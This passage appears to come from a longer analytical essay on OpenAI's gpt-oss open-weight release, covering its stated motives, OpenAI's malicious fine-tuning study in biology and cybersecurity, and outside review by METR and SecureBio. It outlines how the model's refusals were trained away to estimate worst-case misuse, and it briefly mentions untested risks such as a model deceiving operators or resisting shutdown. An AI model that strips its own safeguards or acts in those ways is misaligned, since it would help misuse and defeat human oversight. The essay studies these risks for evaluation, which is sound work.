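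On 31 March Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open model within months. In *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, Goldman (2025) asked people in the industry why. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the software company Databricks, mentioned customers whom ChatGPT and the API couldn't serve, such as a bank that won't let its data leave the building or a factory whose machines have no internet connection. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, thought an open model would also help OpenAI sell its closed ones, because the company could then supply a business with everything from cloud services to software for a single robot. Altman criticised Meta's licence, which shut out services with more than 700 million monthly users, and promised not to do anything so "silly".

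Rao didn't think OpenAI was mainly reacting to DeepSeek, though he expected the company to lose influence and goodwill if it ignored the people building on open models. Others put more emphasis on competition. When gpt-oss came out, heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* described it as apparently a way to stand up to Chinese competitors in particular. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, called it "clearly a strategic response" to open-source competition and noted that OpenAI had declined to publish comparisons with DeepSeek's models or Qwen, the open models from China's Alibaba. DeepSeek is the best-documented pressure on OpenAI at the time, and Altman discussed it in the same session where he conceded the point about weights. But some of OpenAI's other commercial reasons were older and would have remained if DeepSeek had failed.

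The change was awkward for OpenAI, which had previously said that it withheld models partly because Chinese companies would use them to improve their own. On the day of Altman's announcement, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that open models would spread democratic AI around the world and that closed ones would prevent misuse and protect America's strategic advantage. Rao told Goldman that the company was "talking out of both sides". Lehane's two claims are compatible if weaker models are open and stronger ones are closed, but he didn't say how strong a model would have to be to stay closed.

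OpenAI then delayed the model twice. In June, Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) reported that Altman wanted more time because of something "unexpected and quite amazing". In July, a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again, this time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post quoted by BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. His colleague Aidan Clark likewise said that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder (2025).

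The model appeared about three weeks after the date Altman had abandoned. A delay that short did OpenAI little harm, so even a company that only wanted to look careful could have accepted it. The posts do show that Altman went ahead with the release knowing it would be permanent.

### The reasons OpenAI gave for gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), it said that the larger model nearly matched its closed model o4-mini on core reasoning tests. It also said that worst-case fine-tuning did not bring gpt-oss to the High level of its Preparedness Framework, and that this finding informed its decision to release the models.

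OpenAI gave several reasons for wanting to release open models. It said they would help poorer countries and small organisations that couldn't pay for closed ones, and would suit institutions that have to keep data on their own machines. It also said they would help safety researchers. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers, which can reveal that the model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI had deliberately not trained gpt-oss to make its chain of thought look good, and hoped that outsiders would use the models to build systems for monitoring chains of thought.

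OpenAI made a political case the same day in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025). It described AI models as "a form of soft power" and said free American ones would give "swing states" a reason to build on democratic AI instead of autocratic AI. It also said the release was in line with the White House's new AI Action Plan, which favoured open-weight models.

A developer could have given nearly all of these reasons whether or not its leaders believed their warnings. In either case, it would like to win over programmers, please the White House and reach customers who can't use a cloud service, and it could sincerely want to help poorer users. These reasons therefore barely change the odds that the warnings are sincere.

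The hope of helping safety research comes closest to a reason that only a worried developer would have. But OpenAI had avoided directly supervising the chain of thought since o1-preview, its first reasoning model, so continuing the practice required no new sacrifice. A developer that only wanted to seem responsible would also have mentioned it.

The political case also has a weakness. OpenAI published gpt-oss under a licence that lets anyone retrain it, so a government that dislikes the model's values can train them out. The software and habits that grow up around the model would still be American. Someone who sincerely warns of catastrophe might be convinced by another version of the argument, that if the world is going to build on open models anyway, it should build on ones whose developers test for misuse. OpenAI came close to saying this when it called its testing a step towards new safety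 standards for open models.

Releasing gpt-oss put little of OpenAI's business at risk. According to Goldman, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought OpenAI had built it only from components that were already public, so that competitors wouldn't learn its secrets. OpenAI kept the training data private, and GPT-5 was expected within weeks. Rao had predicted in April that OpenAI would choose a model that was "big—but not too big", because it couldn't afford to compete with its own products. It is therefore hard to infer OpenAI's beliefs about catastrophe from the release, because even a company indifferent to catastrophe would have found it attractive.

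In October 2025 OpenAI published two more sets of weights, described in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). These were versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to sort text according to rules the user supplies. A video game forum, for instance, could use them to find posts about cheating. OpenAI based them on a tool it uses to check its own products, so it was sharing a safety method as well as a model. But they are specialised versions of models that anyone could already download, so publishing them adds little to what the gpt-oss release had already shown. In March 2026 OpenAI added ready-made rules for protecting teenagers and repeated, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), that it had published open weights to "democratize access to powerful AI".

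### What OpenAI kept closed

About three weeks before gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice make a weapon. It judged both systems under the same framework and released the weights of only gpt-oss, which it placed below the High threshold.

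OpenAI's later models have moved further up the scale. It reportedly treated the whole GPT-5.6 family as High in both biology and cybersecurity. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, explaining that with the right tools the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In November it launched two successors, and InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that both were Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Of the models OpenAI had offered to the public, GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first it rated High for speeding up AI research.

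| Model | Launch | Level under the Preparedness Framework | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution | Closed |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | Below High, in OpenAI's own tests | Open |
| GPT-5.6 family | 2026 | High in biology and cybersecurity, reportedly | Closed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Closed |
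| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, reportedly | Closed |

OpenAI appears not to have published any other general-purpose language model's weights by December 2026. Its release page lists only new GPT models and an image generator from late September to early November 2026, none of which the company describes as open-weight. OpenAI offered the GPT-6.2 models through ChatGPT and the API, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

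The pattern fits leaders who feared powerful models and thought gpt-oss wasn't one, but it fits a revenue motive equally well. The two motives would lead to different decisions about a dangerous model with no commercial value, or a very profitable one that was clearly safe. OpenAI has had models of the second kind and kept them closed. In 2024 it told the US government that even its most capable models were "not rated as especially risky", while selling access to them. So OpenAI has never published a model just because its danger rating was low, though a High rating may well be enough to stop it from publishing one.

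The lack of a successor to gpt-oss also has at least two possible explanations. OpenAI may have wanted only a single release to answer DeepSeek and then lost interest. Or it may have run out of models that were both safe enough to publish and good enough to attract users. By late 2026, its most expensive products were no longer the only ones with high danger ratings. GPT-6.2 Sol, reportedly rated Critical in cybersecurity, costs a quarter as much as Astra per input token. If OpenAI's cheaper models now reach that level, an open model that stayed below High would have to be much weaker than what its customers are used to. This is speculation, but it would explain the gap without anyone at OpenAI having changed their mind.

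### Whether the warnings softened

Altman sounded less alarmed as the release of gpt-oss approached. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he still wanted researchers to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people intend, before superintelligence became widely available. But he spent most of the essay on the benefits he expected. In November 2026, he and Greg Brockman again warned that people might lose control of AI.

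On a crude reading, OpenAI kept its language models closed when Altman was most alarmed, in 2023 and 2026, and published one when he was least alarmed. This is consistent with his beliefs guiding his decisions, and is weak evidence that the warnings were not always for show. The evidence would be stronger if there had been several releases instead of one general-purpose model in one month. The political climate had also changed by 2025. The White House favoured open models, and an executive with no fixed views might have softened his language and published weights in response.

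In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Ten months later he helped found OpenAI, whose name, according to his co-founder Elon Musk, stood for open source.

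## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse after fine-tuning

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it also published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), which describes its own attempt to make the model dangerous. OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss further, as an attacker might, then measured how much better it had become at biology and at breaking into computers. They call this method malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

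Earlier developers of open models had mostly reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. A refusal rate describes the model as published, but an attacker can alter it. One of OpenAI's tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The published gpt-oss scored roughly 0% because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it scored higher than the experts.

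The team wanted to know how gpt-oss compared with the models people could already use, and how much and how easily an attacker could add to its abilities. They left its official danger rating to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which, according to OpenAI, reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High capability in both fields even after this training. The team tested only the larger of the two models. They used a near-final version, so their scores aren't exactly comparable with those in the model card, which come from the released version.

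### The attacker OpenAI imagined

The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good software for training models, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. A budget of that size could cover the final training run of gpt-oss-120b, which cost an estimated $6 million. The assumption therefore depends more on expertise, and on the cost of the failed experiments and data collection that come before a final run. It is a sensible assumption, because a group that could build its own gpt-oss wouldn't gain much from OpenAI's.

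This attacker is much more skilled than the person in OpenAI's definition of High, which for biology concerns help to a novice. A novice couldn't carry out the training, and Wallace and colleagues point out that even assembling some of the data probably takes more expertise than a novice has. They think this helps them estimate an upper limit on what a novice would gain. A skilled attacker is still the right one to imitate, because one skilled person could do the training once and post the new weights for anyone to download, including novices, as people have already done with "uncensored" versions of many open models.

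OpenAI had an advantage over almost any real attacker because it used its most effective in-house methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. It ran this training on the same system it uses for its own reasoning models. But real attackers have more time, so the "worst case" in the paper's title is best read as the worst a very capable team could manage that summer. In the model card, OpenAI describes its cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds, because better tools or techniques could raise them substantially.

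The researchers described their training only in outline and kept the altered weights private to avoid helping people who would misuse the model. That is hard to object to, but it means outsiders can't rerun the experiment. They can only fine-tune gpt-oss themselves and try to make it more capable of harm than the researchers did.

### Removing the refusals

The simplest attack is to stop the model refusing unsafe requests. OpenAI added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded gpt-oss for complying with them, and its refusals fell to nearly 0%. With only mild adjustment of the training settings, the model could keep its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so an attacker can remove refusals without making the model less capable.

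This result can't have surprised OpenAI, because other researchers had already trained the refusals out of open models, and OpenAI had made "helpful-only" versions of its own closed models for testing, most recently of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI also can't have been relying on refusals to stop a determined attacker when it released gpt-oss, because it had removed them itself and said so publicly.

### Biology

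To make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology, OpenAI trained it to browse the web while reasoning, because the company had found earlier that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. OpenAI also trained the model on biology questions from public and in-house collections, and gave it extra practice at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, the area where it had been furthest behind human experts in early experiments.

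The team then ran four in-house tests, two of which OpenAI had developed with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents. In this table, a "strong expert" is an expert at the 80th percentile, and o3 is the closed OpenAI model the team used as its main comparison.

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
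| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions whose answers people usually learn from experience or from colleagues | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two baselines, about level with o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Short answers on how to fix errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a higher baseline | Below both baselines, below o3 |
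| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers about errors in unpublished procedures that experts have used themselves | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the experts, below o3 |

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from 52 procedures that PhD scientists had carried out in their own laboratories. ProtocolQA uses published procedures, which a model may already have seen in training. OpenAI blocked certain websites to stop models from looking up the answers while browsing. The expert baselines are only approximate. Twelve scientists set the one for TroubleshootingBench and 19 set those for ProtocolQA, and OpenAI's two documents describe the 54% baseline differently. Wallace and colleagues call it the score of a strong expert, while the model card calls it a consensus of experts.

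After fine-tuning, gpt-oss did well on tests of knowledge about biological threats but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. This matters because laboratory work often goes wrong, and novices are the least able to tell why. ProtocolQA, which tests this skill, was especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not exceeded the expert baseline, according to a review by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

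Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the tacit knowledge test and trailed it on the other three. In the model card, however, OpenAI reports that o3 scored highest on all four tests for which it names a leader, including the tacit knowledge test. The results may differ because they come from slightly different versions of gpt-oss. A one-point gap would mean little anyway, since the margin of error on some of these tests is several points wide.

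The version of o3 in this comparison was also helpful-only, and the team used it to estimate how much an attacker could get out of a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. OpenAI had already placed o3 below High, so a model that generally scored lower than o3 should be below High too. This reasoning is sound if OpenAI rated o3 correctly, but any mistake in that rating carries over to gpt-oss. METR also describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High only weeks before it released gpt-oss.

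The team also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of R1 on ProtocolQA and within the margin of error of all three on the written answers. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss beat all three by a statistically significant amount, both before and after malicious training. On most tests, another open model scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser.

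Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. The specialist biology training contributed less, and asking the model the same question many times and taking its most common answer contributed nothing. This makes it more likely that OpenAI came close to the model's real limit, because several different ways of pushing it further had little effect. But it also suggests that an attacker could get most of the improvement for much less than a seven-figure budget, because removing refusals is routine and gpt-oss could already use a browser when OpenAI released it.

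### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks from new technology, ran four more tests with OpenAI. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers what people need to know to work with certain pathogens. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods. World-Class Biology has 70 questions that only a small number of specialists could answer. The best known of the four is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio describes as 322 questions on the practical knowledge that laboratory virologists need, with a focus on troubleshooting experiments. Many of these questions involve images, which gpt-oss can't read, so the team used the 101 that don't require them. Experts averaged 22% on the original version.

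Across the four tests, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The team tested R1 with a browser by using Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appears to run on R1. The team couldn't include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking because both came out after SecureBio had finished.

SecureBio also gave gpt-oss some longer design tasks and had people probe it by hand. OpenAI summarises the whole assessment slightly differently from the paper, putting the fine-tuned model below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". Both descriptions can be true, because a model can match another on short questions and still do worse on tasks with many steps, which are probably closer to what someone making a weapon would need. OpenAI has not published enough detail about the longer tasks for outsiders to judge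 how large the gap was.

SecureBio's tests are somewhat less reassuring than OpenAI's own. The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on ProtocolQA but roughly matched it on SecureBio's tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, considers the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about real biological risk than LAB-Bench, the collection that ProtocolQA comes from, partly because the virology test was designed to test hands-on knowledge. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI gave a lot of weight to one of the less informative tests. However, OpenAI had made ProtocolQA harder and more realistic by turning its multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, and it had added TroubleshootingBench to test hands-on knowledge directly.

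### What halving the biology data did

OpenAI had also tried to make gpt-oss safer before anyone fine-tuned it. It removed hazardous text with filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier closed model, and cut several collections of biology text roughly in half.

To see whether halving the biology in gpt-oss's training data had weakened it, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests of science and mathematics but was trained without the same reduction. They removed o4-mini's refusals in the same way and gave both models biology tests. gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, though it should have done worse if the reduction had weakened it.

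The team concluded that filtering had not produced "easy wins" for safety. They also concluded that an attacker might not get quick results by training gpt-oss on more biology text, since removing half the biology text had made so little difference. That is plausible, but the experiment only weakly supports it. The two models differ in many ways besides their biology data, so another difference could have hidden the effect of the cut. An attacker also wouldn't restore a random half of the biology text. They would look for the most useful documents, including the hazardous ones that OpenAI's filter had removed, and Wallace and colleagues themselves say that restoring those could raise the model's abilities further.

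The comparison tested the halving but not the removal of hazardous documents. OpenAI released gpt-oss with both measures in place, but it had no evidence that the halving made the model safer, and it published the comparison's result.

### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which a player breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line, standard hacking tools and web access. Solutions to many of these puzzles are online, so the team blocked websites with solutions, and saw no sign that the model had cheated. They trained on high-school and university-level challenges and those not classified by level, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

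After this training, the model scored slightly higher on the professional challenges, but the gain was smaller than the margin of error. OpenAI put it 3 percentage points behind o3. The team also tried other methods, including training gpt-oss on another OpenAI model's successful solutions and having it choose between several possible next steps. None of these added more than 4 points.

OpenAI then tested the models on five simulated computer networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, where they had to carry out an attack from start to finish. In one, the model had to break into an online shop by combining several weaknesses, including leaked passwords. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some models succeeded with hints, but the model card records no success even with them. OpenAI had no human scores for comparison but expected a professional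 to solve all five networks and most of the puzzles.

Browsing and removing refusals had produced most of the gains in biology, but neither helped in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks. Even after training, it didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools, used hints poorly and abandoned approaches that were working. The team thought training on more security puzzles was unlikely to fix this, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on long tasks.

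An attacker can also simply keep trying. To estimate how long that would take, the team fitted a curve to the share of professional challenges that gpt-oss solved when it got *k* attempts at each:

share solved = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here *p* is the chance of success in one attempt, and *α* measures how independent later attempts are of earlier ones. If *α* is 1, all attempts are independent. If *p* were 0.05, for example, the model would need about 27 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. With the same *p* but an *α* of 0.5, because the model keeps making the same mistakes, it would need about 730. Using the values that best fitted their data, Wallace and colleagues estimated 367 attempts. They call this a naive estimate, and it is a long extrapolation if they used the 16 attempts per challenge that OpenAI reports in the model card. Elsewhere, they write that reaching 50%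 would take hundreds of attempts, and they don't explain the difference.

Whether 367 attempts would deter anyone depends on the target. A well-funded group could make that many in private, for example when searching open-source software for flaws. Against a live system, each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice. The estimate is therefore more reassuring about direct attacks on a hospital's network than about the discovery of flaws that someone could later use against that network.

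The cybersecurity result is the clearest in the study, because the model failed even on easy networks and several methods of improving it barely helped. But the result depended on gpt-oss being poor at long tasks in general, and newer models are better at them. Thirteen months later, OpenAI rated a closed model Critical in cybersecurity, so it isn't safe to assume that a later open model would also fail.

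### What the study could have missed

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they might have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training data was small and covered skills unevenly. For example, it included many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were also basic, and other researchers have got better results by having a model keep track of its progress and hand parts of a task to other copies of itself. A patient attacker could fill each of these gaps, and so might get more out of the model than these tests did.

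OpenAI's comparison with other open models has a different bias, because the team didn't fine-tune R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking for misuse or give them the same tools. An attacker could still improve those models, while gpt-oss was tested at close to its best, so the comparison exaggerates its lead. This strengthens the claim that the release added little to existing risk, but it doesn't help establish how dangerous gpt-oss was in itself. The comparison with o3 is less biased in this way, because o3 had a browser and, in biology, no refusals.

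On some tests, particularly in cybersecurity, small differences between models may also be due to chance, because the range of plausible scores is several percentage points wide. The gap of 3 to 5 points over R1 in SecureBio's results is small, though it should be steadier than a single result because it is an average across four tests.

The scores may also leave out practical factors, such as how easy a model is to run or how often it makes things up. Gpt-oss makes things up often. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers 78% of the time when it couldn't browse. Browsing should reduce these errors. An expert following the model's instructions in a laboratory could catch many of the errors that remain, but a novice would be much less likely to.

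The most serious limitation is that the team tested the model but not people using it, even though the High threshold for biology is about novices. The team asked the model mostly harmless questions about steps they thought would hold an attacker back. This is understandable, since it would be dangerous to have volunteers build a real weapon, but someone still has to judge whether the scores mean the model has reached the threshold. A model could fail ProtocolQA and still save a beginner months of reading, or pass it and be useless to someone with no lab experience.

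The researchers called the added risk from the release small but said their results were noisy, and warned that a series of such releases could still lead to High capability. They also expected small open models to reach High eventually if progress continued, and said developers would then need new protections, such as ways to stop people training a model for particular tasks. Such protections are still scarce. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of the field, sets out 16 unsolved problems and describes research on safety tools for open models as limited.

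### The danger OpenAI chose to measure

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers using AI to speed up AI research, but the team didn't fine-tune gpt-oss for this. To reach the framework's High level, a model would have to help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer working as their assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss wasn't close, and that a little more training was unlikely to change this because the model had already been trained on many software and research tasks.

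For AI research, OpenAI ran its usual tests only on the model without the malicious training. They included fixing faults in real software, reproducing changes that OpenAI's engineers had made to its code, and replicating published AI research. OpenAI reports that o3 and o4-mini performed best overall, though gpt-oss was only two percentage points behind o4-mini at reproducing the engineers' changes. The cybersecurity experiment gives some support to the decision not to fine-tune the model for AI research, since more training did little to improve its ability to work through long tasks. Still, OpenAI assumed that fine-tuning wouldn't help with AI research and didn't test this as it had for biology and cybersecurity.

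This matters for the question of belief because AI research is the part of the framework closest to the extinction warnings. If AI systems could improve their successors without much human help, people might lose control of the process, the kind of outcome Altman and Brockman described in 2026. In malicious fine-tuning, by contrast, the danger always comes from a person misusing the model. The team measured how much gpt-oss would help that person, but not whether it would deceive the people running it, resist being shut down or pursue aims of its own.

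Leaving this out was reasonable for a model that couldn't get through an easy simulated network without hints. Someone terrified of superintelligence could have approved the same tests, reasoning that gpt-oss was nowhere near it, and so could someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy, since terrorists and hackers are a danger on either view. The choice of tests is therefore almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's leaders believe the larger warning.

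The testing is better evidence that OpenAI took misuse seriously, because a High result could have stopped a release that OpenAI had already announced. OpenAI also published findings that a company interested only in looking careful might have left out, such as how easily the model's refusals could be removed, that the data reduction showed no benefit, and that its fine-tuned model was generally the best of the open models at biology. But none of these findings threatened the release, so publishing them did OpenAI much less harm than a High result would have.

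In the original abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the researchers wrote that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe that the net new harm from the release "is limited". The new wording expresses only the researchers' belief, and only about gpt-oss. They may have made the change to stay anonymous, because ICLR doesn't tell reviewers who wrote the papers, and "our decision to release the model" would have revealed who wrote this one.

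## Who checked the gpt-oss tests, and what they could not check

Wallace and colleagues measured how dangerous gpt-oss could become, but left the final judgement on risk to "a holistic process" that also considers how attackers might act and which safeguards are available. Three outside reviewers commented on their method before the release, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing. The company's leaders then published the model. How much this should reassure an outsider depends on whether any of these people could have stopped the release and would have done so if the results had been bad.

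### From the scores to the release

The outside reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied AI agents that attack software. They could only advise. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, can recommend approving a release, testing further or strengthening the protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

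| Who | Part in the decision | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's researchers | Ran the tests and reported the scores | The scores, and an outline of the training |
| METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang | Recommended changes to the method | OpenAI's summary and METR's own account |
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviewed the testing and advised leadership | Its conclusion, without its reasons |
| OpenAI's leadership | Made the final decision | General reasons for publishing open models |
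| Board committee | Oversees leadership's decisions | Nothing about gpt-oss in the model card |

The Safety Advisory Group used the scores to reach a rating below High. In the model card, OpenAI doesn't say how the group weighed one test against another, whether any member disagreed, or what it advised about the release itself.

The group had no veto, but a High rating would still have mattered, because OpenAI requires High models to have safeguards that few open releases could keep in place. To release the model anyway, the company's leaders would have had to reject the rating or break the policy. But they weren't neutral about the rating, because Altman had publicly promised an open model four months earlier.

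### What METR's review changed

In October 2025, eleven weeks after the release, METR published its own account of the review. METR had made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. OpenAI had first sent the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and results and transcripts from o4-mini, the closed model on which it had already tried the method. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss in light of their comments, so the reviewers could improve the test but hadn't seen gpt-oss's results when they commented. METR judged OpenAI's response by reading the published paper.

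Some of the changes were substantial. METR reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA, the test of fixing errors in published laboratory procedures, had overestimated models' performance. OpenAI corrected the test and reran it on every model. METR also suggested training gpt-oss on biology material more like ProtocolQA, so OpenAI added procedures with errors inserted by its o3 model. This training targeted gpt-oss's weakest skill, so it made a High rating more likely. A company that wanted outside review only for appearances would have had little reason to accept the suggestion, unless it expected the gain to be small.

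The two organisations count the changes differently. METR says OpenAI indicated that it had incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table lists eight as implemented, five of them urgent. METR classes its sixth urgent recommendation as partly addressed, which may explain the gap. OpenAI's model card gives only combined totals for the three reviewers: 22 recommendations received and 11 acted on, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. These totals don't fit METR's figures, because they would mean that SecureBio and Kang made only five recommendations between them but six urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged suggestions that more than one reviewer made.

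### The unpublished thresholds

The recommendation that METR considers only partly addressed was about the threshold for High capability. METR had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat, and for the reasons behind them. OpenAI answered that it decides through the holistic process Wallace and colleagues describe. When METR raised the matter again after seeing the published paper, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. Pre-registering a threshold means fixing it before seeing the results, so that nobody can move it to get the answer they want. OpenAI didn't share the thresholds with METR, or explain why it had chosen them or how it had registered them. In its model card, OpenAI nevertheless lists clarifying its criteria among the recommendations it implemented.

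Without the thresholds, an outsider can't tell how close gpt-oss came to a High rating. Of the five biology tests in the model card, the fine-tuned model beat the human baseline on two, fell short on two, and scored between two expert baselines on the test of tacit knowledge. If a High rating required beating the experts on every test, gpt-oss clearly did not qualify. If it required beating them on most tests, the rating would depend on which tacit knowledge baseline OpenAI used.

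OpenAI has hinted at the rule. It calls a strong expert's score on TroubleshootingBench an "indicative threshold", and says it kept ProtocolQA as "a required component of the assessment". The second phrase could mean that a model must pass ProtocolQA to be rated High, or only that OpenAI must run it. TroubleshootingBench also complicates the claim of pre-registration. OpenAI lists the test among the improvements it made after hearing from the reviewers, so it probably set that threshold fairly late. That could still have been before it tested gpt-oss, but OpenAI hasn't published a date.

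METR's account has a gap at the same point. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI did ask it to remove one passage, saying that drafts of the paper are confidential. The passage was in METR's discussion of whether OpenAI had made its criteria clear, and it referred to differences between the early draft and the published version. Those differences may have been trivial, but if OpenAI had changed how it described the criteria, comparing the two texts would be one of the few ways for an outsider to find out.

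METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. As a compromise, it suggests that developers could update them regularly, as long as they show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that relies on them. It is reasonable not to rely on fixed numbers alone, because test answers can leak onto the internet and a model can do well on paper without being much use in a laboratory. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework openly allows for judgement as well as fixed numbers, as METR acknowledges. But a company can publish a threshold and still explain why it departed from it. Disclosing thresholds seems unlikely to help an attacker, since OpenAI has already published the expert scores.

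### What the reviewers were not asked

OpenAI would consider only suggestions about drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests. They had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, use data that OpenAI could obtain, and be feasible within 14 business days. An earlier version of its guidelines had also invited ideas for making the model safer. The time limit made sense for a company about to launch a product, but it ruled out most of the research that would have directly tested whether the model met the definition of High. For example, a trial comparing novices' laboratory work with and without the model would almost certainly take longer.

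METR wasn't asked whether OpenAI should release the weights, and it didn't try to assess the model's abilities as a whole. It was asked whether OpenAI had explained its thresholds clearly, not whether they were right. The mention of METR in the model card therefore doesn't mean that METR endorsed the release.

The review also left out anyone with more resources than the attacker OpenAI had imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and publishes the new weights. The start-up might mean no harm, and the people who later misused its model wouldn't need its money or skill. This is a strange case to exclude from a study of open weights, because OpenAI couldn't refuse the start-up or monitor what it did. It is, however, much harder to simulate.

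These terms weren't unusual for OpenAI. METR's report on a later closed model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, carries a similar notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text.

### The recommendations OpenAI declined

OpenAI explained why it had rejected three urgent recommendations. METR thinks OpenAI at least partly addressed all of METR's six urgent recommendations, so the three rejected ones presumably came from SecureBio or Kang.

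One reviewer wanted OpenAI to have the model produce several answers on every test and keep the best. OpenAI said it had already tried this on some tests and expected little further gain from rerunning the rest.

OpenAI also refused to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds, despite the objection that the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI agreed that the test had limitations but said it gave a unique signal about safety, and that wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release. Keeping the test was scientifically defensible, but it made a High rating harder to reach and may have affected the rating. If OpenAI required a model to beat the experts on every test, then o3, the main model it compared gpt-oss with, stayed below High only because of its results on ProtocolQA and the new TroubleshootingBench.

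The last of the three concerned an attacker who asks a closed model for most of what they need and turns to gpt-oss only when the closed model refuses. The reviewer wanted OpenAI to estimate how well the two models would do together. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refuse the questions in these tests, because nearly all of them are harmless in themselves, so the calculation wouldn't reveal much about real malicious tasks. The objection is fair, but it leaves the danger of combining the models unmeasured.

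OpenAI gave no reasons in the model card for the other eight recommendations it didn't act on.

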